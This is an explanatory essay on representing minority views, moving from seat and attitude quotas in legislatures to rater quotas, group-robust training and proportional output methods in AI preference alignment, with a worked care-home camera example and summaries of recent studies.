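A quota for an opinion creates jobs that depend on the opinion's survival. A councillor who holds a seat reserved for opponents of a bridge has a reason not to be persuaded that the riverbank is firm enough to support it. In Northern Ireland, members who are neither unionist nor nationalist have weaker votes, which discourages people from leaving those two camps. Mill wanted members to give one another reasons, but this is pointless if the rules penalise anyone who accepts them.

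Suppose one of the two councillors changes her mind. If she loses her seat, the rule punishes her for listening. If she keeps it, the 25 voters have one representative instead of two until the next election. Harvard would have faced the second problem in an extreme form, because a tenured professor hired for her views may stay for 30 years.

The climate assembly avoided this problem by recording people's attitudes only once, when they joined, and dissolving after a few months. Members could change their minds freely, and the next assembly would draw on a new poll. Temporary bodies can therefore use attitude quotas with much less risk of freezing a division than permanent ones can. A permanent body can give its quota an end date, but India's reservation was set for ten years and is now in its eighth decade, which suggests that beneficiaries are good at getting quotas extended.

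Removing a quota does not end the division between the two sides. A flood-prone district will keep losing votes on drainage whether or not anyone calls it a minority. A quota does the most harm where opinion would otherwise have shifted, and little harm where people's interests, such as those that come from living beside a river, keep them divided.

### Representing arguments instead of people

Several of these difficulties come from attaching each opinion to a person who must keep holding it. The political theorists John Dryzek and Simon Niemeyer proposed in *Discursive Representation* (2008) that a body could represent discourses as well as persons. A discourse, in their sense, is a shared way of understanding a subject, including what matters in it, who is responsible and what can be done. One person may hold several. A voter may think about the care home as a daughter, a taxpayer and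 a former nurse, and one representative is unlikely to represent all three views.

Their main argument resembles Mill's case for better decisions. If the aim of a discussion is to weigh every relevant consideration, each important discourse should be present, and the number of people who subscribe to it matters less. They imagined a "Chamber of Discourses" that could work alongside an elected parliament.

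They suggested finding the discourses with Q methodology, a survey technique from psychology. Researchers collect a few dozen statements that people make about an issue. Each participant sorts the statements from strongest disagreement to strongest agreement, with a fixed number at each level, so nobody can agree strongly with everything. Researchers then use factor analysis, a statistical method, to find groups of people who sorted the statements similarly. The researchers treat each group's typical ranking as a discourse, and the people whose rankings come closest to it are candidates to represent it.

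A small version with five statements and four of the town's voters shows how this works.

| Statement | Dora | Emil | Fay | Gus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residents' safety comes first | 2 | 1 | −2 | 1 |
| Cameras would deter abuse by staff | 1 | 2 | −1 | −2 |
| Families should decide | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| The home needs more carers, not more equipment | −1 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| People are entitled to undress in private | −2 | −2 | 2 | 0 |

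The similarity between two people is the sum of the products of their scores for each statement, divided by ten, the largest possible sum. It ranges from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for opposite ones. Dora and Emil score 0.9, so they share a discourse about safety. Dora and Fay score −1. Fay and Gus would both vote against the cameras, so a quota based on that vote would treat them as interchangeable, but they score only 0.2. Gus cares about safety and thinks cameras will be used to replace carers, which is a different argument from Fay's.

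The method deals with some of the earlier objections. It can identify a minority within a minority without anyone campaigning for recognition. A consistent ranking of 40 statements is harder to fake than one answer about concern, though a well-informed impostor could still do it. If Gus changes his mind, someone else can speak for the discourse he left.

Dryzek and Niemeyer's chamber does not suit a body that takes binding votes. If the council gave three of its nine seats to each discourse, the 75 voters who want cameras would have three councillors, and the 25 opponents, who are split between two discourses, would have six. The chamber makes sense as a place to test arguments, with the final decision left to a body that weighs views by how many people hold them.

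Voters also do not choose these representatives and cannot remove them. Dryzek and Niemeyer answer that representatives must keep speaking in terms that people who share the discourse would recognise. This is a weaker check than an election, and somebody still has to judge whether the representatives have met the requirement.

Researchers also make choices that affect who is represented. They decide how many discourses to keep, and the statistics do not determine the number. If they keep only two in the town, Gus is grouped with Fay, and the seat goes to someone who talks about privacy. The climate assembly's organisers similarly grouped the "not at all concerned" with the "not very concerned". Researchers also choose the statements. Without the one about carers, Gus could not have shown that his objection was different.

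## Do quotas on human raters protect minority views in AI training?

A small group of people, known as raters, help train an AI model by comparing its answers. Their choices affect what the model later tells millions of people who had no say. A developer could reserve places among the raters for people with a minority view, as a legislature reserves seats. Whether this helps depends on how the training combines the raters' choices.

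### How raters' choices become a model's answers

The standard way to combine raters' judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes as "used by all of the leading labs". The developer starts with a model that can already write fluent answers. Raters then choose which of two answers to a question they prefer. The developer learns a score from these choices and trains the model to produce answers that score well, as *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) explains.

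The score comes from a second model, the reward model, which the developer fits so that differences in score predict the raters' choices. In the usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−g), where g is A's score minus B's. If the scores are equal, the chance is 50%. If raters choose A 75% of the time, the odds are three to one and g is ln 3, about 1.1.

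When the developer trains the original model towards high scores, it also subtracts a penalty for moving far from the starting model. Without the penalty, the model might drift towards strange answers that score highly only because no rater ever saw anything like them. The best trade-off between score and penalty has a simple form, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes as the starting model "tilted by exponentiated reward". For two answers, it comes to this:

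new odds of A = old odds of A × e^(g / penalty weight)

Suppose someone asks the model about the town's dispute over bedroom cameras in the care home. Answer A recommends the cameras for safety, and answer B opposes them for privacy. The raters split 75 to 25, like the town, and the starting model is equally likely to give either answer. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the odds of A after training are e^(10 × ln 3) = 3^10, or 59,049 to one, so the model recommends the cameras about 99.998% of the time.

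The table shows how often the trained model gives the minority's answer, for different shares of raters who prefer it.

| Raters who prefer B | Model gives B, penalty weight 1 | Model gives B, penalty weight 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | about 1 time in 6 trillion |
| 25% | 25% | about 1 time in 59,000 |
| 40% | 40% | 1.7% |
| 45% | 45% | 12% |
| 49% | 49% | 40% |

If a quota raises the share of raters who hold the privacy view from 5% to 25%, it corrects the makeup of the rater pool but hardly changes the model's answer. Like two councillors facing a bloc of seven, these raters are represented but have no power over the outcome. A much weaker quota would help them more if the penalty weight were 1, because the model would then give each answer as often as raters chose it.

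A quota matters far more when it changes which side is larger. Suppose 60% of the public prefers B but only 40% of the raters do. Making the raters match the public raises B from 1.7% of answers to 98.3%. Quotas on raters are therefore good at restoring a majority view that a skewed pool has turned into a minority, but bad at protecting views that only a minority of the public holds.

These figures assume that every rater judges the same pair and always picks their own side, that there are enough comparisons to measure the split exactly, that the developer does not rescale the scores, and that training continues until it reaches the best trade-off. Real training usually stops well before that, so real models are less lopsided. The figures also assume that the starting model favours neither answer, though it would have to favour B by 59,049 to one for the two to end up level. A real answer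 can also mention both safety and privacy, which a choice between A and B leaves out.

### Disagreement as noise

The Bradley–Terry formula gives the same scores for two very different groups of raters. In one, 100 people are undecided, and each picks A three times out of four. In the other, 75 people always pick A and 25 never do. Both groups choose A 75% of the time, but only the second contains a minority that loses every time. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) makes the general point that RLHF treats differing preferences as noise instead of as a sign that people want different things. Training away the 25% would be sensible if those choices were mistakes.

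Most questions have more than two possible answers, so the choice of answers to compare matters too. With unlimited comparisons and a flexible enough reward model, the model's scores rank answers in the same order as the Borda count, according to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026). The Borda count is a voting rule that scores each answer by how often raters choose it over another answer, averaged across all the other answers. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) credits the result about reward models to Siththaranjan and colleagues.

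Suppose the raters also see a compromise that allows cameras only if the resident agrees. The 75 like A best, then the compromise, then B. The 25 like the compromise best, then B, then A. A is preferred to each of the other answers by 75% of raters. The compromise is preferred to A by 25% and to B by 100%, an average of 62.5%, so A ranks first.

If a developer adds two reworded versions of B, 100% of raters prefer the compromise to each of them. This raises the compromise's average to 81%, while A's stays at 75%, so the compromise now ranks first although no rater has changed their mind. A developer can therefore help or harm a minority by choosing which answers raters compare, even without changing the raters.

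### Seats on a simulated jury

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) was an early attempt to give minorities a fixed share of the judgement. It dealt with deciding whether an online comment is toxic, a simpler task than writing answers. The people who label comments for such systems disagree a great deal, and the usual practice was to train on the majority's label as the truth. *Jury Learning* proposed keeping each person's labels separate and letting whoever runs the system decide which kinds of people should judge.

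Their software learns to predict how each labeller would rate a new comment. A moderator specifies a jury, for example six men and six women, split evenly among four ethnic groups. The software then draws labellers who fit the description and averages their predicted ratings. It repeats this many times and reports the middle result. It can also find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the decision.

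Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries. The moderators' juries had 2.9 times the original data's share of non-white people and 31.5 times its share of non-binary people. These juries changed 14% of the classifications.

Because the ratings are averaged, a large enough minority on such a jury can decide the outcome if its members feel strongly, which it could not do in a majority vote. Suppose 12 jurors rate comments from 0 to 4, and the site removes anything that averages 2 or more. If nine jurors rate a comment at 1 and three rate it at 4, the average is 1.75 and the comment stays. If seven rate it at 1 and five rate it at 4, the average is 2.25 and the site removes it, although most of the jury found it nearly harmless.

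The 14% figure shows that the jury's makeup affects decisions, but not that the new decisions were better. The jurors' ratings are also predictions based on each juror's own past labels, and no one on the jury reads the new comment. And because the moderator picks the jury, minorities have seats only if the moderator chooses to include them.

### A panel of 145 raters

More recently, an experiment by Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, applied quotas to raters the way citizens' assemblies apply them to members. They call their method Democratic Preference Optimization. They used PRISM, a public collection of conversations with AI models that, unusually, records its raters' personal characteristics. After processing, they had 57,750 comparisons by 1,394 people.

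Sana and colleagues set quotas for ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age to match the US adult population. The largest panel that could meet all seven sets of quotas, within a tolerance of 10% for each category, had 145 members. Many different panels of that size met the quotas, so they chose one by lottery, using an algorithm that makes the least likely rater's chance of selection as high as possible.

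They then trained models in two ways. The "Hard Panel" version used only the 5,737 comparisons from one panel of 145 raters. The "Soft Panel" version used everyone's comparisons but weighted each rater by their chance of being drawn. They compared these with a model trained on the full pool, one trained on 230 raters whom PRISM had marked as representative of the United States, and one with no such training. All the models were small, with one to eight billion parameters.

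The test used 75 principles for AI behaviour that about 1,000 Americans had proposed and voted on in an earlier project. GPT-5.2, a language model from OpenAI, wrote 40 questions about each principle. It then ranked the five models' answers to each of the 3,000 questions from best to worst, five times. For the largest models, the Hard Panel's answer beat the full pool's in 61.8% of comparisons, and the Soft Panel's beat the full pool's in 52.0%. The Hard Panel's answer also beat that of PRISM's representative sample in 57.6% of comparisons. The order was the same at all three model sizes.

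The large gap between the two panels is odd. Sana and colleagues prove that the Soft Panel's training goal equals the average of the Hard Panel's goal over all the panels the lottery could draw. If the results depended mainly on demographic balance, the two should have done about equally well.

The amount of data may explain some of the gap, since models trained on fewer comparisons did better. Every model trained for the same number of steps, so training used each of the Hard Panel's comparisons about 20 times and each of the full pool's only twice. PRISM's representative sample, which finished second, had 9,541 comparisons, each used about 12 times. Sana and colleagues also tried shorter training for the two small sets, so that those models changed no more than the others, and the ranking stayed the same. But this shorter training still used each of the Hard Panel's comparisons more than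 12 times. The researchers did not train a model on 145 raters drawn without quotas, which would have been the natural check.

The Soft Panel is a better guide to the quotas' effect because it used the same comparisons as the full pool. Its 52.0% is only two points above chance, with a margin of error of about 1.4 points. Even this may overstate the quotas' effect, because the Soft Panel also stopped prolific raters from counting for more than others.

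The quotas were demographic, so a panel could meet all of them and still include nobody who held a given opinion. Sana and colleagues acknowledge that quotas are "imperfect proxies for values". Their quotas were loose proxies even for Americans' values, since only 56 of the 145 panel members took part from the United States.

Suppose the town has 30 older voters, of whom 15 object to bedroom cameras, and 70 younger ones, of whom ten object. A pool of 100 raters with only two older people would contain about 15 objectors. A quota of 30 older raters would raise the number to 25, the same as in the town, as long as the older raters resemble the town's older voters. But people who rate AI answers online are probably more comfortable with technology than others their age. If only a fifth of the older raters object, the pool would have 16 objectors, hardly more than before.

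An attitude quota like the one Climate Assembly UK used would select raters directly by their opinions. That is practical for an assembly with one subject, but raters judge answers on thousands of subjects. Someone who holds a minority view on cameras may hold the majority view on taxes, so no panel of 145 could match the public on every question.

The test also does little to measure whether a model reflects minority views. The 75 principles were chosen by vote, so a model could do well on them while ignoring every view that lost. Sana and colleagues used a penalty weight of 0.1, the same as in the care-home calculation. Their training method skips the separate reward model, but its best trade-off is the same. The panel changes whose choices go into that calculation, but the calculation still favours the larger side.

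### Training for the worst-off group

If the problem lies in how training combines raters' choices, a developer can change the training goal. MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2024, sorts raters into groups with similar preferences and learns a separate score for each group. It then trains a single model to make the lowest group's average score as high as possible.

In the care-home example, suppose each of the 75 gets a satisfaction of 1 from answer A and 0 from answer B, and the 25 get the reverse. Ignoring the penalty for moving away from the starting model, always giving A produces an average satisfaction of 0.75, but the 25 get 0. Under the worst-off rule, the model gives each answer half the time, and both groups get 0.5. If there is also a compromise that everyone rates at 0.6, the model always gives that instead. Compared with always giving A, this raises the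 minority's satisfaction from 0 to 0.6 and lowers the average from 0.75 to 0.6.

The worst-off rule ignores the size of groups. If 99 people wanted A and one wanted B, and there were no compromise, that one person would still get B half the time. Connecticut's caps on party seats have a milder version of this flaw. The worst-off rule also makes it very valuable to be recognised as a group, because any recognised group gets equal standing with everyone else put together.

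A related method, Group Robust Preference Optimization, gives more weight during training to whichever group's choices the model predicts worst. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, point out that this limits the largest error but doesn't compare each group's result with the best result achievable for that group. Suppose one group's raters click at random. No model can predict their choices, so their error stays the highest and the method keeps giving them more weight, while a second group, whose choices the model could easily learn, doesn't get that extra weight.

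The remedy closest to a viewpoint quota is a guaranteed minimum. Brodkey and colleagues describe a 2026 method by Latham and Moharrami that maximises the whole population's satisfaction while guaranteeing each protected group a set minimum. With a minimum of 0.3 for the 25, the model would give A half the time and the compromise half the time. The 75 would get 0.8, the 25 would get 0.3, and the average would be 0.675. The majority loses less than under the worst-off rule, but somebody has to set the minimum and decide which groups are protected.

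### A separate score for each group

MaxMin-RLHF learns a separate score for each group and then trains one model. A developer can also stop after learning the scores and judge answers for each group by that group's score. Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) argue in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* that merging preferences into one score is itself unfair to minorities, because a preference's influence then depends on how often it appears in the data.

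One experiment used 60 simulated raters, with one group each preferring short, detailed or technical answers. An algorithm sorted the raters' 971 comparisons into three clusters without knowing the groups, and each cluster got its own score. Using separate scores instead of a single one raised the share of choices predicted correctly from 46.9% to 67.9% and narrowed the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups from 15.9 percentage points to 9.6.

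The experiment is better evidence for separate scores than for the claim about majorities. Gopinadh and colleagues call one group the majority and the other two minorities, but each had 20 raters, so group size alone cannot explain why the single score worked better for one group. The single score also did worse than guessing, which would get about half the choices right. This suggests that it was bad at predicting three conflicting tastes in general. The researchers never trained a model on the scores, so the experiment cannot show how such a model would have answered people in any of the groups.

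In *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, Wang, Peters and colleagues at Apple (2026) tried a similar idea at a later stage of training. A common training method has a model write several answers to the same question and rewards those that score above the batch's average. The researchers argue that this favours people who are easy to please. In their illustration, answers for a majority group score about 0.8 on average and answers for a minority group about 0.3. An answer that scores 0.4 with the minority is good by that group's standards but falls below an average taken across both groups. They therefore compare each answer with the past average for the same group.

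The paper's method correctly predicted which of four films a user would watch next 65.77% of the time, compared with 63.79% for the ordinary method. The improvement is small, and each user had their own right answer, so users were not competing over a shared result.

Both methods need to know or guess which group a rater belongs to. Most collections of comparisons do not record this, and recording it raises privacy concerns. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* proposes learning the range of preferences from anonymous comparisons. Halpern and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Brodkey and colleagues, learn a set of scores that together reproduce the raters' split on each pair. For the care home, three out of four scores would favour cameras and one would favour privacy, without anyone having to say which group they were in.

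### Is a good average good enough?

Defenders of RLHF reply that it serves a varied population better than its critics suggest. The two sides disagree about how well it satisfies people on average, which depends on how much a rater's choice between two answers reveals about the strength of their preference.

Suppose the 75 mildly want the cameras, with satisfaction of 0.2 from A and 0 from B, while the 25 strongly object, with 1 from B and 0 from A. Always giving A produces an average satisfaction of 0.15, and always giving B produces 0.25, so B is better for the town as a whole. If everyone always picks the answer they prefer, A still gets 75% of the choices. But people with mild preferences tend to waver. If everyone's choices instead follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with the gap in satisfaction in place of the gap in score, the 75 pick A only 55% of the time and the 25 pick B 73% of the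 time, so A gets 48% of all choices and narrowly loses.

When raters' choices are less random, it is harder to see how strongly they feel. If the gaps in satisfaction count four times as much, the 75 pick A 69% of the time and the 25 pick B 98% of the time. A now wins with 52% of all choices, and training widens that lead.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the harm as distortion, which is the highest achievable average satisfaction divided by the average the trained model achieves. In the last example, a model that always gave A would have a distortion of 0.25/0.15, or about 1.7. They show that in bad cases the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially as choices become firmer. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) argues that reward models miss differences between people and so fail to maximise average satisfaction.

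Oko, Ulichney and colleagues reply in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026) that the exponential growth in distortion comes from a mismatch in the data. Distortion can grow this way when raters compare answers unlike those the starting model would write. If the compared answers come from the starting model and the developer caps extreme scores, distortion grows only in proportion to the firmness of people's choices. No method that learns from such comparisons can do better by more than a constant factor. The paper's plain-language summary concludes that RLHF "does not usually break down simply because users have diverse preferences".

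This is a good but limited defence of RLHF as a way to raise the average. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) shows that after RLHF training, giving some raters slightly more weight could still raise total satisfaction, while giving others more could lower it. RLHF guarantees only that these effects cancel out on average. The two results are compatible because a method can be nearly optimal and still have room for improvement.

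The defence does not answer the complaint about minorities. In the earlier case where everyone cares equally, the 75 get 1 from A and the 25 get 1 from B. Always giving A produces an average of 0.75, the highest possible, so the distortion is exactly 1. The model is perfect by the utilitarian standard, even though the 25 get nothing. The average stays as high as it can be even if the same 25 people lose on question after question.

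Brodkey and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania therefore measure distortion within each group. Their method learns from one comparison per person and gives different mixes of answers to people in different groups, which may overlap. They prove that, with enough data, every group gets a fixed fraction of what the best single mix of answers for that group would give it. The fraction is about 92% for the hesitant choosers in the care-home example and 48% for the firm ones. It approaches 100% when nearly all of a group's members share a favourite answer and training can move the model far enough to give that answer. The method can therefore do more for a group based on a shared opinion than for one based on age, whose members may disagree.

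Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, with six overlapping groups based on traits such as age, gender and expertise. The worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08 under their method, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning from human feedback. Nash learning gives the whole population one mix of answers, chosen so that no other permitted mix would beat it in paired comparisons. They did not test ordinary RLHF.

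Serving all four coffees in equal proportions gave the worst-served group a distortion of 1.12, also better than Nash learning. Training for the whole population had raised average satisfaction but left several groups worse off than no training would have. This is the most direct evidence in the dispute that a better average can leave a minority worse off. However, disagreements about coffee are milder than disagreements about privacy, and the researchers had deliberately included groups with unusual tastes.

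The method needs data on which groups a person belongs to, both during training and when the model answers them. A chatbot with user accounts may have that data. But the model must also be able to give different people different answers, and many decisions made with AI don't allow that. For example, the model that summarises the town's comments on bedroom cameras writes one page for the whole council, so the same page has to cover the views of both the 75 and the 25.

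## Can an AI system be required to give minority views a share of its answers?

A quota on raters controls who helps train a model, but the model can still leave the minority's view out of what it writes. A quota on the output could instead require a quarter of the council's one-page summary to present the objections to bedroom cameras. The town would then need a way to decide what goes in that quarter and to check that the 25 objectors recognise their view in it.

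### Statements as candidates

*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) treats such a summary as an election in which the candidates are statements. The winners form a slate, a short list of statements that together represent the opinions of a larger population. Nobody can list all the candidates in advance, because someone could always write another statement, so voters can't rate them all.

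A language model gets around this in two ways. It uses what a person has already written to predict how well a statement would capture their view, and it drafts new statements for people who seem likely to agree. An algorithm then builds the slate from these drafts. For a slate of four representing 100 people, it finds the 25 people who rate each draft highest and scores the draft by the lowest rating among them. It adds the draft with the highest score to the slate, sets aside that draft's 25 supporters, and repeats the process with the other 75.

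If the model's predictions and drafts are perfect, the slate satisfies balanced justified representation, a stricter version of the test for approval elections. A slate meets this standard if each person can be matched to one statement, with equal numbers of people per statement, without neglecting any group large enough to deserve a statement. A group is neglected if all its members would give the same other statement at least a certain rating, and none of them rates their own matched statement that highly.

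In symbols, let n be the number of people, k the number of statements, u_i(α) person i's rating of statement α, and ω(i) the statement matched to person i. Each statement gets n/k people, rounded up or down. A slate passes if some matching ω leaves no group S, statement α and rating θ that meet all of these conditions:

- |S| ≥ n/k
- u_i(α) ≥ θ for everyone in S
- u_i(ω(i)) < θ for everyone in S

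The statement α can be any that someone might write, whether or not it is on the slate.

With 100 people and four statements, n/k is 25, so the town's 25 objectors are just enough to claim one statement. Suppose everyone rates statements for their own side 6 and statements for the other side 1. A slate of four statements for cameras fails because all 25 objectors would rate a privacy statement 6. A slate with two statements on each side also fails, because it matches 50 people to the privacy statements, and at least 25 of them would prefer a statement for cameras. Only a slate with three statements for cameras and one for privacy passes. The original justified representation would even accept three statements for privacy and one for cameras, since it does not require each statement to stand for the same number of people.

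The proof that the algorithm works is short. Suppose 25 people would all give some statement a 6. Until the algorithm sets one of them aside, it can choose their statement. If it chooses another one instead, the other statement's 25 supporters must all give it a 6 too, including the first of the original 25 to be set aside.

### A pilot on abortion

Fish and her co-authors tried the method on American opinion about abortion in August 2024. They asked 100 US residents to answer four open questions, sum up their position in three sentences, and rate five sample statements. OpenAI's GPT-4o did the predicting and drafting. Of the five statements on the slate, three supported abortion rights and one opposed abortion. The fifth expressed discomfort with abortion but supported legal abortion in cases of special hardship.

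A new sample of 100 people then rated the statements on a seven-point scale from "very poorly" to "exceptionally". The researchers assigned 20 people to each statement, choosing the assignment that gave the highest average rating. Eighty-four people said their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one chose a rating below "well".

For comparison, the researchers also simply gave GPT-4o everyone's written answers and asked it for five statements. On that slate, 78 people rated their match as highly, which makes the 84 less impressive. Choosing the best matching after people have rated the statements makes any reasonable slate look better.

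A search for neglected groups found a slightly larger difference between the two slates. On the simple slate, the largest group whose members all gave the top rating to the same statement from the other slate, and a lower rating to their own statement, had nine members. On the algorithm's slate, the largest such group had five members, and the statement they preferred would make abortion a crime in every case. A group needs 20 members to claim one of five statements, so neither slate failed this check, although nobody can check a slate against every possible statement. The group of five is too small because a quota on outputs, like a quota on seats, has a minimum group size.

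The guarantee also assumes that the model never errs, but GPT-4o's predictions of people's ratings were off by 0.93 points on average. When two ratings differed, it put them in the right order 87% of the time. The model can also fail to draft a minority's view, and that minority would then lose its statement before anyone rated a draft. *POW* (2025) found that most of the models it audited would not or could not argue for authoritarian positions, though successive versions of Meta's Llama covered a wider range of positions.

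Fish and colleagues suggest a sensible safeguard for high-stakes uses, in which participants rate one another's statements as well as the slate, and the organisers reject the slate if any of those statements reveals a neglected group.

### Proportional space

A sequel with the same main title, *Generative Social Choice* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025), replaces the fixed number of statements with a limit on their total length in words. Each person controls an equal share of the words. If the council's page is limited to 200 words, each of the 100 voters controls two, so the 25 objectors control 50.

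A word budget helps a minority whose members object for different reasons, as the town's objectors do. On a slate of four statements, the 15 who care about privacy and the ten who worry about staffing are each too few to get their own statement, so they would have to share one. With a word budget, the 15 can have a statement of 30 words and the ten one of 20.

The sequel also proves a weaker guarantee that holds despite mistakes. If predicted ratings can be wrong by one point, a group has a valid complaint only when another statement beats its members' own by more than two points. If the model's drafts win only 80% as many supporters as the best possible draft would, a group must be 1.25 times as large to be sure of the same space. The town's objectors could then count on 40 words instead of 50. Such errors hurt small groups the most, since they have the fewest words to lose.

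Boehmer and colleagues use a simple case to show why a view's share of the space matters as well as its inclusion. Nine people hold an opinion and one holds the opposite. A slate with one short statement for each side gives everyone a statement they fully agree with, but a reader would think that opinion was evenly divided. Under the balanced standard, statements for the nine must fill nine-tenths of the space.

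A proportional rule therefore limits the minority's space as well as guaranteeing it. That suits a summary meant to tell councillors what the town thinks. It suits a search for overlooked facts less well, because the one engineer who knows about the riverbank gets two words. (They could be "riverbank soft", which might do.)

The researchers tested their system, PROSE, on three sets of drug reviews and on proposals for improving Bowling Green, Kentucky, with 41 to 80 people in each set. The statements matched to people received average ratings of 3.4 to 3.9 on a scale from 1 to 6, compared with 2.5 to 3.3 for four simpler methods. The researchers could not ask the reviewers for ratings, so GPT-4o supplied those too, through a different and more careful prompt. Until real people rate the slates, these results mostly show that two uses of the same model agree.

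### The minority's answer, one time in four

A slate works for a report, but a chatbot often gives a single recommendation. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes population-proportional alignment, in which the model's choices follow group sizes across many conversations. If w is the share of raters who like an answer best and π is how often the model gives it, then π/w should be at least some level α for every answer. Perfect proportionality means that α is 1, so in the town, the model would recommend cameras 75% of the time and oppose them 25% of the time.

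They combine this requirement with three others. Monotonicity requires that the model not give an answer less often because raters have moved it up their rankings. Pareto efficiency requires the model to favour one answer over another if everyone prefers it. Population-bounded manipulability limits how far a group can raise its favourite's share by misreporting its other preferences.

One simple rule meets all four: pick a rater at random and give that person's favourite answer. Social choice theorists call this random dictatorship. The rule requires knowing everyone's favourite, but developers usually collect only choices between two answers, which are not always enough to work out how many people like each answer best.

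Kim's team therefore estimate an upper limit on the share of people who like each answer best. If 25% of raters choose an answer over the alternative that does best against it, at most 25% can like it best, since a person's favourite wins all of that person's comparisons. The model then gives each answer in proportion to its limit. With only two answers in the town, the limits are 75% and 25%, which exactly match the shares of people who prefer each answer.

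Adding more answers can reduce the minority's share. Suppose raters also see a second wording of the pro-camera answer, and both sides split evenly between the two wordings. Each wording wins 50% against the other and 75% against the privacy answer, so its ceiling is 50%. The privacy answer's ceiling is still 25%. The ceilings add up to 125%, so the privacy answer gets 25/125, or 20%, which is a fifth less than it got when the pro-camera answer had only one wording.

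Proportionality also conflicts with majority rule. Kim and colleagues prove that no method can both guarantee every group some fraction of its share and always pick the answer that beats each rival in a majority vote, when such an answer exists. They add a setting that lets a developer move between these two goals.

In a test with 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, the ordinary RLHF objective left at least one group with no chance of getting its favourite. At the most proportional setting, the worst-served group got 49% of its due share, but raters preferred the recommended film to a random one only 60% of the time, down from 78%.

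The results for language models were much weaker. The table shows what fraction of its due share the worst-served group received from a small model after training. The baseline is direct preference optimisation, a common, simpler alternative to RLHF.

| What the groups disagreed about | Proportional method | Direct preference optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Favourite colour | 9% | 0% |
| Level of expertise in answers | 14% | 13% |
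| Style of answers | 50% | 38% |

The gain is negligible for expertise. Another model sorted the answers about expertise and style into groups, and its mistakes make those figures less precise. So far, the method's mathematical guarantee is much stronger than its results in a chatbot.

Even if it worked perfectly, a proportional chatbot would be odd to use. Everyone who asked about the cameras would have a 75% chance of hearing the case for safety and a 25% chance of hearing the case for privacy, whichever side they were on, and nobody who asked only once would know that the other answer existed. The 25 who favor privacy would hear their own view a quarter of the time instead of never. But across the whole town, the share of people who hear their own view would fall from 75% to 62.5% (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

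The council has the same problem with its one-page summary. It reads only one, and a summary drawn this way would leave out the minority three times in four and the majority one time in four. The rule is worse on questions of fact. If a quarter of the town thinks the river never floods, a quarter of the people asking about houses beside it would hear that the houses are safe.

A correct overall split can also hide errors about particular groups. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give the example of two groups of equal size, where 80% of one and 20% of the other prefer the same option. A model that swapped the two groups' opinions would still match the overall 50–50 split. A developer who wants to know whether a minority is fairly represented has to check that minority's figures separately.

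### Every reasonable view in one answer

An alternative is to put the competing views in the same response. In 2024 Sorensen and colleagues named this Overton pluralism, after the Overton window, the range of opinions that people treat as acceptable in public debate. A response meets this ideal if it includes every reasonable answer to the question. Sorensen's team count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if large parts of the population would agree with it, so somebody still has to decide how large those parts must be.

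*Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models' answers cover the range of people's views. The researchers recruited 1,208 people to match the US population and used 60 contested questions. For each of three questions, a participant wrote down their view, rated from 1 to 5 how well eight models' answers represented it, and voted on other people's statements. The researchers used the votes to group people by viewpoint, and counted a viewpoint as covered by an answer if its holders gave that answer an average rating of at least 4.

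On average, the models covered between 35% and 41% of the viewpoints on a question. Counting a viewpoint as covered if any of the eight models covered it raises the average to only 69%. All eight models came out by April 2025, so the scores may not describe current systems. The test is also demanding, since someone who finds their view in one sentence out of ten may not rate the answer a 4, which means "mostly represented".

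This score counts every viewpoint equally. A second version weights each viewpoint by the number of people who hold it. Suppose a summary of the camera dispute covers the 75 people who want safety but leaves out the 15 who care about privacy and the ten who worry about staffing. Its equal-weight score is 33%, because it covers one of three viewpoints, but its weighted score is 75%. A developer who trained a model to raise the weighted score would have little reason to add the smaller views. The equal-weight score protects those views better, but it would reward a developer as much for including a view held by two people as for including one held by 75.

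The models' average weighted score was 48%, lower than the 52% they would have got by satisfying only the largest group on each question, so they were not simply siding with majorities. Larger groups felt only slightly better represented than smaller ones. Because the models in this test also failed to represent the majority surprisingly often, a quota for minorities would not fix every gap in representation.

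Covering more views may also make a model look biased. Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared their results for seven of the models with an earlier study of perceived political slant and found that those that covered more viewpoints tended to be seen as more slanted (a correlation of −0.41). Seven models are too few to establish this, but it is plausible, because a bland answer can seem neutral by leaving out everybody's reasons. A developer who aimed only to avoid complaints of bias might cut the passages that a minority would want.

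There is little other evidence. Among 70 works available by mid-October 2026, Wu and Bodhwani found only four that met their criteria for work on this kind of coverage. All four looked at a population as a whole rather than at whether answers covered the range of views within a particular country or social group.

### When the outcome cannot be divided

Suppose the care home installs the cameras and an AI assistant manages the recordings. A daughter asks to see last night's footage of her father's bedroom. Of the 100 voters, 75 would let her see it and 25 would refuse. The assistant can explain both positions in proportion to their support, but it must then either show her the footage or not.

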